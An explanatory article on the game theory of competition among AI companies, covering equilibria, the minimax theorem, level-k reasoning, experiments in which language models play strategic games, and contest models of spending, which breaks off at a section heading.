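# Game theory of the AI race: what happens when every side competes strategically

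## The competitors, the prize and the basic ideas of game theory

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the states where they work, to build more capable artificial intelligence systems than their rivals. Game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies choices in which what one side gets also depends on what the others choose. A company deciding when to release a system, how long to test it or how many chips to rent has to guess what its competitors will do, while they try to guess what it will do. A company that predicts its rivals well can launch before them, or stay out of a market that they are about to flood. But its rivals can hire skilled people too, which raises the question of whether anyone gains if every AI developer reasons equally well about the others.

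Poker players as a group can't come out ahead, because every chip that one player wins is a chip that another has lost. AI development resembles poker in some ways, but the market grows, the competition uses up money, and an accident at one company could harm all the companies and everyone else.

### Who competes, and for what

The American companies OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) have traded the top places since 2023. Meta and xAI follow in the United States, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Companies release new models in clusters. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases in ten days, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November to Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, with launches by Alibaba and OpenAI in between.

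The governments of the United States and China also compete, starting from unequal positions. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI.

Revenue is the easiest part of the prize to measure. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. The filing reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. This fourteenfold growth suggests an expanding market more than customers taken from rivals. But Anthropic has to keep releasing new models to sustain its revenue. More than 80% of its latest quarterly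 revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

A lasting technical lead would be worth far more. One proposed way to gain one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, so whoever is ahead also moves faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this to be Anthropic's core business plan and reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. It is not clear whether recursive self-improvement would put one company beyond its rivals' reach. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend on Epoch's main index, and Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research may be speeding up progress, but they add that the score is a single data point.

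Military advantage is harder to value, but public evidence from computer security gives some idea of it. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, worked backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to approved security customers. A state can use such a tool to fix its own computers or break into someone else's.

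### The terms, with a small example for each

Suppose two companies, North and South, must each concentrate on one field, coding or mathematics. Customers will pay $10 billion for coding tools and $6 billion for mathematics tools, and if both companies choose the same field, they split its revenue equally. North and South are the players, the parties whose choices the model describes. A payoff is what a player gets from a result, measured in whatever the player cares about, which here is billions of dollars. The table gives North's payoff first.

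| | South: coding | South: mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| **North: coding** | 5, 5 | 10, 6 |
| **North: mathematics** | 6, 10 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If South goes into coding, North earns 5 in coding and 6 in mathematics, so its best response is mathematics. If South goes into mathematics, North earns 10 in coding and 3 in mathematics, so its best response is coding. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice, one with North in coding and South in mathematics, and the other with the reverse. Each company would rather be the one in coding, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which one will be.

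Now suppose the market for mathematics shrinks to $4 billion. If South codes, North earns $5 billion by coding and $4 billion by doing mathematics. If South does mathematics, North earns $10 billion by coding and $2 billion by doing mathematics too. Coding is now a dominant choice, meaning that it pays more whatever the other side does. The same holds for South, so both code and earn $5 billion each, a total of $10 billion, although the two fields together would have brought in $14 billion. This is an equilibrium because neither side can earn more by changing its choice alone, but an equilibrium need not be the best result available. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium leaves both sides worse off than they could have been.

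An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who makes it. Suppose North can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of safety testing, but doing so adds $1 billion of expected damage, of which North itself would bear $50 million. North gains $150 million on balance, so it skips the month, even though the world as a whole loses $800 million.

For disasters that might happen at any time, risk can be measured by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. With an invented hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, which leaves a risk of 18%. At 4% a year, the risk is 34% over ten years but only about 18% over five. Someone who argues that a faster race is more dangerous therefore has to show that the yearly rate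 rises by a larger factor than the dangerous period shrinks.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Rank works this way, since a company that climbs to first place pushes another down. The game between North and South is not zero-sum, because in its original form the payoffs add up to 6, 10 or 16 depending on what the two choose. A game is positive-sum if the players as a group come out ahead and negative-sum if they come out behind. For example, the game would be negative-sum if the two companies each spent $6 billion pursuing a single contract worth $10 billion.

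Whether a game is negative-sum or positive-sum can depend on who is counted as a player. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. According to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak, the price of AI text processing has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. Price cuts like these are negative-sum for two sellers competing for a fixed set of customers, but if the customers are counted too, the game may well be positive-sum. The real players' interests are also not completely opposed. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, supplies it and resells its models, so when Claude takes a customer from Gemini, Google recovers some of its loss.

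### Three things that people call a race

In a contest with a finish line, the first player to cross it takes the prize and the competition ends, as when companies pursue the same patent. In AI, the finish line would be a system whose owner could never be caught, which recursive self-improvement might produce. An early lead, even of a year, matters only because it improves the chance of finishing first, and finishing first by a week is enough to win the whole prize.

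An arms build-up has no finish line. Each state adds weapons because the other's weapons threaten it, and it cares about the gap between the two stocks. A state that stops adding grows weaker relative to its rival. If both add equally, both spend money and the balance of power stays the same. The offensive use of AI in computer security is somewhat similar, but software that finds flaws also helps to fix them.

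In ordinary commercial rivalry, the company with the best model this month sells more this month, the company in second place still sells a good deal, and both try again with the next release. A lead is therefore worth roughly the extra sales made while it lasts, and customers benefit throughout.

These differences determine how much a company should be willing to sacrifice for a lead. People arguing about "the AI race" often assume the stakes of a contest with a finish line, even though the competition looks like commercial rivalry from day to day. It helps to know how long leads have lasted.

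### How close the competition is

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how long each leading model stayed on top. The count, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in July, begins with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and these 17 held it for a median of about seven weeks.

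| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week figure overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because a company often beats its own record. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini at the top, and the two models kept the company in front for 194 days. By Epoch's scores, four successive OpenAI models held first place from April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. Globaia, a third-party website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 occasions when the record passed from one company to another between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026. That is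 one change every three to four months, though Globaia may treat near-ties differently from Epoch.

Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model's estimated score exceeds the previous best, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 169. By Epoch's count OpenAI kept its lead, but the scores were too close to show which model was better.

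The companies drew closer still in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is about four months of progress, which is large by recent standards. Eight days after Fable's record, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi notes in *AI #195* matched Fable on the index.

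A separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gives a similar picture, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Carbon next at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. There may be no single lead, since North and South could each be first in a different field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that when GPT-6 Astra first topped Epoch's index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

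The gap between countries is larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier. That gap is still small compared with the years it takes to develop a new fighter aircraft.

All these figures describe models that outsiders could test, and a company may have a better one in-house. The figures fit commercial rivalry well, but they don't rule out a contest with a finish line, because the lead could also change every few months in the early stages of such a contest.

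### What "does the advantage dissolve?" can mean

The question of whether equally skilled rivals cancel out each other's advantage combines at least four separate questions. One is whether better strategy moves a company up the ranking. If North and South improve by the same amount, the natural guess is that it does not, and a lead that changes hands every few months seems to support that guess.

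Two companies that are equally good at predicting each other can both gain in absolute terms, even though neither outwits the other. In the original game, where mathematics is worth $6 billion, two companies that cannot predict each other may both rush into coding and earn $5 billion each. If they predict each other well enough to split the fields, one earns $10 billion and the other $6 billion.

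AI companies also spend money to keep up with one another. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak. If its rivals match such sums and the ranking stays the same, the companies will all have spent more without improving their positions, though some of the money will have bought better products.

The danger to everyone can change while the competitors' relative positions stay the same. If two companies each cut their testing by a month, they remain level, but the hazard rate rises for both of them and for people who never entered the competition. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warned investors that its use of AI to speed up its own research may advance its models faster than its safety work. It also warned, according to Yeni Şafak, that its own precautions might make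 its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer. In that case, the careful company loses ground, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to other people, including its competitors.

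## Why equal skill cancels out in a zero-sum game

If two players in a zero-sum game have equal positions and are equally good at predicting each other, neither has an advantage. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1928.

### The minimax theorem

In rock-paper-scissors, a player with predictable moves loses, so a good player has to choose at random. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each possible action. Let the table A show what North wins for each pair of actions, which is also what South loses, since the game is zero-sum. If North chooses among the rows with probabilities p and South chooses among the columns with probabilities q, North's average winnings are pᵀAq, the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the chance that it comes up.

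Suppose North has to announce its probabilities in advance, and South then picks the reply that hurts North most. The highest average that North can secure under this handicap is its maximin value. Now put the handicap on South, so that South announces q and North replies as well as it can. The lowest average to which South can hold North is the minimax value. North is at least as well off when South carries the handicap, so the minimax value can't be below the maximin value. Von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the two are equal:

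max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = v

The number v is the value of the game. North loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, because South still doesn't know which action will come up. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) gives the classic argument for playing this way. A maximin strategy guarantees North an average of at least v against any opponent, however well that opponent forecasts.

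### Why a symmetric game is worth nothing to either side

A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same options and each would get the other's result if they swapped places. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper wins a point against rock, so rock loses a point against paper. If A is the table of one player's payoffs, a symmetric zero-sum game satisfies A = −Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.

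If both players use the same probabilities p, North's average winnings are pᵀAp. This is a single number, so transposing it doesn't change it, and pᵀAp = pᵀAᵀp. Because Aᵀ = −A, it follows that pᵀAp = −pᵀAp. Only zero equals its own negative, so any strategy earns nothing on average against itself.

North can't guarantee itself more than zero, because South could copy whatever North does, so the maximin value is at most zero. South can't hold North below zero either, because North could copy South, so the minimax value is at least zero. The two values are equal by von Neumann's theorem, so v = 0.

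Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. The table shows North's points.

| | South: rock | South: paper | South: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North: rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **North: paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **North: scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose South plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If North notices and always plays paper, it wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Then South learns to play each action a third of the time. Paper now wins as often as it loses, and so do rock and scissors. North is as skilled as before, but its average gain falls to zero because South no longer makes a mistake that North can exploit.

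North also had to take a risk to collect its 0.25 points. If it had played each action a third of the time, it would have averaged zero even against South's bad habit. Instead it always played paper, and it would have lost a full point every round if South had switched to scissors. Brandl and Brandt trace this dilemma to Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 "reluctant duelist", who can exploit a flawed opponent only by giving up the safe strategy. Some AI developers try to build programs that can exploit opponents and still play safely. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program for simplified poker that learned to take advantage of flawed opponents while still holding up against equilibrium play.

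When both players have strategic skill, it puts neither ahead, but either would fall behind by giving it up alone. Suppose both have reached the equilibrium, and North then dismisses its analysts and drifts into playing rock half the time. South responds by playing paper, and North loses an average of 0.25 points a round. If both players dismissed their analysts together and fell into the same habit, they would again average zero and could save the analysts' salaries, but whichever did so first would risk losing to the other.

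### Equal skill in unequal positions

In the next game, both players can play perfectly and one of them still wins. The table again shows North's points.

| | South: left | South: right |
|---|---|---|
| **North: top** | 2 | −1 |
| **North: bottom** | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that North plays top. If South plays left, North averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. If South plays right, North averages −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. North's guarantee is the smaller of these two averages. It is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.4, which gives North 0.2 points a round. By the same calculation, South should play left 40% of the time, which holds North to 0.2, the lowest average South can enforce.

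After a hundred rounds North will be about 20 points ahead, although South has made no mistakes. South would lose 2 points a round if it always played left. Skillful play reduces that loss but can't remove the disadvantage of South's position.

Tournament organizers offset the advantage of a better starting position by having players swap seats. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) had each pair of AI models play 40 chess games, with each model playing white in 20, and dealt every sequence of poker hands twice with the cards exchanged. Averaging over both seats makes any two-player zero-sum game symmetric, with a value of zero. Competitors in AI can't swap positions, so they can't average out an advantage such as the United States' large lead over China in computing capacity.

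### Thinking one step further than the rival

So far, we have assumed that a skilled player plays the equilibrium. Real players often reason in a more limited way, by guessing what the other player will do and responding to that guess. Economists call this level-k reasoning. As *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) defines it, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

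If a level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors favours rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock. Each level beats the one directly below it, but level 3 loses to level 1 because paper beats rock. A player who thinks two steps further than its rival loses because it has prepared for a rival who thinks further than the one it faces. To win, a player must think exactly one step further, which requires knowing how far the rival thinks. Two players at the same level draw.

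It can be hard to tell how deeply a rival can reason. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, points out that a player may stop at level 2 because it can't go further, or because it believes its opponents stop earlier and sees no reason to continue. Both explanations predict the same moves, so a company that makes shallow decisions may be capable of much deeper ones, and a rival that relies on the shallowness could be surprised.

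Level-k reasoning is also only a rough description of how people behave. Goeree and García-Pola tested it in a range of laboratory games and rejected its predictions about people's choices in most of them and about their beliefs in all of them. In one pair of games, level-k predicts the same choices, but people played the two quite differently. The point about relative depth doesn't depend on these details, though, because anyone who bases a move on a guess about the rival will do badly if the guess is wrong.

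### What happens when language models play each other

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test using GPT-4, a language model long since overtaken. Five players each picked a number from 1 to 100, and whoever came closest to 80% of the average won the round. If everyone else picks at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 40. If everyone else works that out, the best choice is about 32, and so on downwards. "Direct" players just answered the prompt. "K-level" players first simulated each opponent's choice separately, then picked their own number in response.

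| The player | Its four opponents | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 0.43 |
| K-level | Direct | 0.82 |
| K-level | K-level | 0.52 |
| Direct | K-level | 0.04 |

The baseline is the 0.43 win rate that direct players got among themselves. It differs from one in five or one in two because all players who tied for closest won the round. A player who was the only one predicting its opponents nearly doubled the baseline, but most of that gain disappeared when every player did the same. The last row shows how much worse a player did when it was the only one without the skill.

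The researchers also tried a player who simulated one more level. It won 0.60 of rounds against ordinary K-level opponents, up from 0.52, but only 0.77 against direct ones, down from 0.82. Both changes would be expected if success depends on relative depth, but each figure comes from ten games of ten rounds, so a drop of 0.05 could easily be chance. In a two-player negotiation, K-level players won 70.8% of games against direct players and 50% against each other. The 50% was guaranteed, because when a method plays itself, one copy's win is the other copy's loss.

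Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a much larger test with newer models, a poker tournament among ten that were available in February 2026. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The models could see the earlier hands of each 100-hand session, including the opponent's cards, so they had a chance to learn each other's habits. The table gives their winnings in big blinds, the larger of poker's two compulsory bets.

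| Model | Company | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 46.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 29.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | −94.9 |

Apart from rounding, the winnings add up to zero, and they would still do so if better models replaced all ten. GPT-5 mini alone accounts for about two thirds of the losing models' combined losses. Grok 4 came third despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because it won by large margins and beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. Much of the apparent strategic strength in this table is winnings from one weak player, which would stop if that player improved or left.

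The results also suggest that strategic skill varies from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker but had the highest rating at chess, well above GPT-5.2. Its advantage grew during the game against every chess opponent except Gemini 3 Flash, which had nearly the same rating and stayed close to even with it. Similarly, two AI companies could be equally good strategists overall, but if one is better at pricing and the other at timing its releases, their skills would not cancel in either area.

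Playing a strategy that guarantees a draw doesn't require a large model. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained to choose minimax-optimal moves in a board game. It drew all 16 of its games against a commercial model from one of the faster, cheaper ranges. However, only 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal, and it lost 84 games to stronger models. The theorem's guarantee applies only to a player who follows the whole strategy, so a player who follows most of it can still lose.

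Current models often fail at this step. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a game in which Row tries to match Column's choice and Column tries to avoid a match. In one version, Row earned $80 if the two matched on the first option, $20 if they matched on the second and $10 otherwise. Row should choose the first option only half the time, despite the larger prize, because Column will avoid it if Row favours it. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose it at least 95% of the time. Human subjects in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

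Many of the models worked out the right strategy but didn't follow it. Foster read a sample of their reasoning and found that in every sampled reply from Gemma 4, a Google model, it calculated the correct probabilities and then settled on one option anyway. In one reply, it wrote that it ought to flip a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one". Foster then offered the models a random number generator. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it most of the time, and an opponent could gain nothing measurable by studying their choices. The other four remained predictable enough for such an opponent to earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

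Although this game isn't zero-sum and the models weren't playing each other, the weakness would also matter in a zero-sum game, where equal skill cancels out only if both sides are hard to predict. Foster warns that if several companies delegate decisions to the same model, a rival who learns the model's habits from one company could use them against the others.

### Which AI competitions meet the conditions

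The average payoff of zero in rock-paper-scissors depends on four conditions: the players have equal positions, the total is fixed, thinking uses no resources, and nobody outside the game gains or loses. Competition for first place on a capability index has a fixed total, since only one company can be alone at the top. The leading American companies are also in roughly equal positions, at least over a few months. Cancellation is therefore most plausible in the competition for rank, but even there, thinking uses resources and outsiders gain or lose.

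Predicting a rival takes computation. Zhang and colleagues' K-level players used about 125,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game, against 15,000 for direct players. If predicting the rival in rock-paper-scissors takes 0.1 points off a player's score each round, two skilled players each end up at −0.1, and neither can stop predicting without losing 0.25. AI companies also pay for chips, staff and electricity to keep up with each other, which costs far more than the thinking.

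The competition also affects outsiders, who gain from price cuts and lose from skipped safety tests. They can end up better or worse off even when the players' gains and losses sum to zero.

Total revenue isn't fixed, as Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in a year suggests. When the total can change, equal improvements in skill can leave both players better off or both worse off. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of both. In a prisoner's dilemma, two GPT-4 players that did not anticipate each other cooperated in all ten games. When both reasoned at level 3, they betrayed each other in all ten, and both did worse. In another game, five players bid each day for water, and nobody got any if the highest bids tied. Direct players survived an average of 5.9 days when playing each other, while K-level players survived 6.8. Avoiding ties would help the whole group, but with ten games per setting, the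 difference may be luck.

The United States and China do not compete from equal positions. Skill still cancels out in a weaker sense, because neither side can improve on the value of the game, but that value favours the side with the stronger position. Equally skilled strategists would therefore tend to preserve the American lead in computing capacity.

The theorem also covers only two players, and the AI race has many more. Suppose three companies each choose heads or tails, and any company that differs from the other two pays each of them a point. The game is symmetric and zero-sum. But if two of the companies secretly agree to make the same random choice, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point a round. No strategy can prevent this, even if the third company is as skilled as the others.

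### The cost of treating a growing market as a fixed one

A company that wrongly believes it is in a zero-sum game may choose its strategy by assuming the worst about its rival. In the original game between North and South, coding is worth $10 billion and mathematics $6 billion. Coding earns a company at least $5 billion and mathematics at least $3 billion, so a company that assumes the worst chooses coding. If both companies reason this way, they both choose coding instead of splitting the fields, and earn $5 billion each.

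Randomising helps a little. A company that chooses coding with probability 3/8 averages $5.625 billion whatever its rival does. That is less than the $6 billion the worse-off company gets when the two choose different fields, but more than the $5 billion each earns if both choose the better field, so caution isn't obviously foolish when the companies can't agree on who goes where.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, studied how much players generally lose through this kind of caution. They compared players who always use maximin, the strategy with the best worst case, with players who choose equilibrium strategies. The cautious players don't always do worse when the game isn't zero-sum, as the next game shows. Its payoffs are ranks from 1 to 9, where higher is better, and each player picks a single option.

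| | South: X | South: Y | South: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North: X** | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| **North: Y** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| **North: Z** | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

The only equilibrium in definite choices is for both to play Y, which gives each of them 5. North's lowest possible payoff is 1 with X, 3 with Y and 4 with Z, so a cautious North plays Z, and so does a cautious South. Two cautious players get 6 each, more than two equilibrium players. When a cautious player meets an equilibrium player, the cautious one gets 4 and the other gets 3.

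Z isn't a best response to Z, since North could switch to X and get 7. The cautious players do well here because neither switches. If both did, each would fall to 1.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that examples like this survive small changes in the payoffs, but so do the opposite examples. Across all symmetric three-option games with ranked payoffs, neither approach does better on balance. With only two options per player, shared caution can never beat every equilibrium for both players. Their result therefore removes a general argument against zero-sum thinking without providing one in its favour. Whether caution leaves an AI company worse off depends on the payoffs it faces, which nobody knows well.

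In a zero-sum game, protecting yourself and holding your rival down are the same thing, but in other games they can be different strategies. An AI company might protect itself by building a product that sells well whatever its rival does, or it might hold its rival down by selling below cost. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if both players choose the strategy that most limits the other's best possible payoff, neither can get more than in their worst equilibrium. In one of their games, players get 6.125 each if both protect themselves, 5.75 in equilibrium, and 4.5 if both hold each other down.

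## What equally matched rivals spend to stay level

Two companies that match each other's every move stay level, but both still pay for the moves. Economists study this spending using contests, games in which players spend resources they can't recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the rivals together spend competing for it.

### The Tullock contest

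The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980 to study lobbying. North spends x, South spends y, and North wins a prize worth V with probability x/(x + y). A company that spends twice as much as its only rival therefore wins two times out of three. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the fraction can also stand for a share of the prize, such as a share of a market.

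North's average payoff is Vx/(x + y) − x. Another dollar of spending raises North's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², which is worth Vy/(x + y)². North should keep spending until that value falls to one dollar, which happens when Vy = (x + y)². The same reasoning for South gives Vx = (x + y)². Both conditions hold only if x = y, so Vx = 4x² and each side spends V/4.

Each company spends a quarter of the prize, wins half the time and nets V/2 − V/4 = V/4 on average. Together they spend half the prize. If the prize is $36 billion, each spends $9 billion and nets an average of $9 billion. If each had spent $1 billion, they would have had the same even odds and netted an average of $17 billion. But neither could trust the other to stop there, because if South spends $1 billion, North's best response is to spend $5 billion and win five times out of six.

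North's best response is largest when South spends $9 billion. If South spends $16 billion, North should cut back to $8 billion because winning has become too expensive.

With n equal players, each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they use up (n − 1)/n of the prize.

| Equal rivals | Share of the prize used up | Share each nets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% |
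| 10 | 90% | 1% |

The table assumes that everyone chooses at the same time, though AI companies often see what a rival has spent before they choose. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that taking turns changes nothing for two equal players, but that even a small number of players taking turns can together spend almost as much as the prize is worth.

The losses also depend on how reliably the bigger spender wins. In the basic formula, a company that spends half as much as its rival still wins a third of the time. If the formula uses the squares of the two amounts, the smaller spender wins only a fifth of the time. An extra dollar then improves the odds more between equal rivals, so each spends V/2, and together they spend the entire value of the prize. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), this happens whenever the exponent on spending is two or more.

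### The all-pay auction

A contest that leaves nothing to luck can be described as an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Suppose North and South each plan to spend $20 billion on the $36 billion prize. Either could add a dollar and win for certain, so both have a reason to spend more. At $36 billion each, they would lose $18 billion on average, and either would do better by spending nothing. But if South spends nothing, North needs only a dollar to win, and South would then do better by spending two dollars.

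No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, so the companies must randomise. In equilibrium, each picks an amount between zero and $36 billion, with every amount equally likely. If South does this and North spends $12 billion, North wins a third of the time and collects $12 billion on average, which just covers its cost. North also breaks even on average with any other amount in that range. Each company spends $18 billion on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth, and neither expects a profit.

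Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, prove that any number of equal players together spend, on average, exactly what the prize is worth. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* calculates that half the time, two players together spend more than the prize is worth, and that this share falls only to 44% as the number of players grows without limit.

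Unequal players waste less. Baye and colleagues treat a player as stronger if it values the prize more or can compete for it more cheaply. If the prize is worth $36 billion to North and $18 billion to South, North nets $18 billion on average and South nets nothing. Their combined spending averages $13.5 billion, down from $36 billion when both value the prize at $36 billion, because South often stays out and North never needs to bid more than $18 billion.

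People in laboratories spend even more than equilibrium predicts. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) describes the first laboratory test of the Tullock contest, in which pairs competed for $8. The predicted spending was $2 each, but they spent $2.24. Across a sample of 30 contest experiments, the median excess was 72%, which in a two-player contest would use up 86% of the prize. Some people evidently pay for the pleasure of winning, since more than 40% of participants still spent money when Sheremeta offered a prize of zero.

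Executives with billions at stake may be more careful than students with a few dollars, but they may also overrate what their own spending achieves. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that this mistake draws more players into the contest and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when confidence is very high relative to the number of players, it lowers spending, because a company that thinks it has nearly won sees little reason to spend more.

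### When both sides adopt the same technique

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a technique doubles the effect of each dollar its owner spends in a Tullock contest. The technique might be a more efficient way to train models or a better way to predict when the rival will release one.

If only North has the technique, it wins with probability 2x/(2x + y). North's last dollar is worth 2Vy/(2x + y)² and South's is worth 2Vx/(2x + y)². Both values must equal one dollar, so the companies still spend equal amounts, now 2V/9 each. North wins two thirds of the time and nets 2V/3 − 2V/9 = 4V/9. South nets V/3 − 2V/9 = V/9.

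If both sides have the technique, North's chance of winning is 2x/(2x + 2y), or x/(x + y). The doubling cancels, so each side nets V/4, the same as if neither had the technique. Their total spending rises from 4V/9 back to V/2. In Corchón's general formula, two players who value the prize equally each spend q₁q₂V, where q₁ and q₂ are their chances of winning if they spend the same amount. They spend the most when those chances are even.

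Suppose the technique costs c. Before that cost, a company that adopts it gains 4V/9 − V/4 = 7V/36 if its rival lacks the technique and V/4 − V/9 = 5V/36 if its rival already has it. With a prize of $36 billion, these gains are $7 billion and $5 billion. The table shows the net payoffs in billions of dollars if the technique costs $3 billion, with North's payoff listed first.

| | South: adopts | South: declines |
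|---|---|---|
| **North: adopts** | 6, 6 | 13, 4 |
| **North: declines** | 4, 13 | 9, 9 |

Adopting pays more whatever the other company does, so both adopt, and each ends up with $6 billion instead of $9 billion. In general, if c is below 5V/36, both adopt and each ends with V/4 − c, which is c less than if the technique had never existed. The loss is therefore largest when the cost is just below that threshold. In the example, a cost just under $5 billion leaves each company with little more than $4 billion.

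When adopting costs between 5V/36 and 7V/36, only one company adopts. At a cost of $6 billion, the adopter nets $10 billion and the other company nets $4 billion, which would fall to $3 billion if it also adopted. The companies are equally skilled but earn different amounts, and the payoffs don't determine which one adopts. Above 7V/36, neither adopts.

Quick copying can change the decision. Suppose the companies compete for $36 billion every year, and South can buy the same technique seven weeks after North introduces it. North's head start earns it only 7/52 of $7 billion, or about $0.9 billion, which doesn't cover the $3 billion cost. North would adopt the technique only if it expected South to do so anyway. But a company that never adopted it would fall behind by $5 billion a year, so both could end up paying just because each expects the other to.

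The result also depends on luck playing some part in the contest. In an all-pay auction, where the higher spender always wins, if only one company has the technique, it nets $18 billion before paying for the technique, and its rival nets nothing. If the rival adopts it too, both net nothing, so the rival has no reason to catch up and only one company adopts.

### Patent races and the effect of a clear lead

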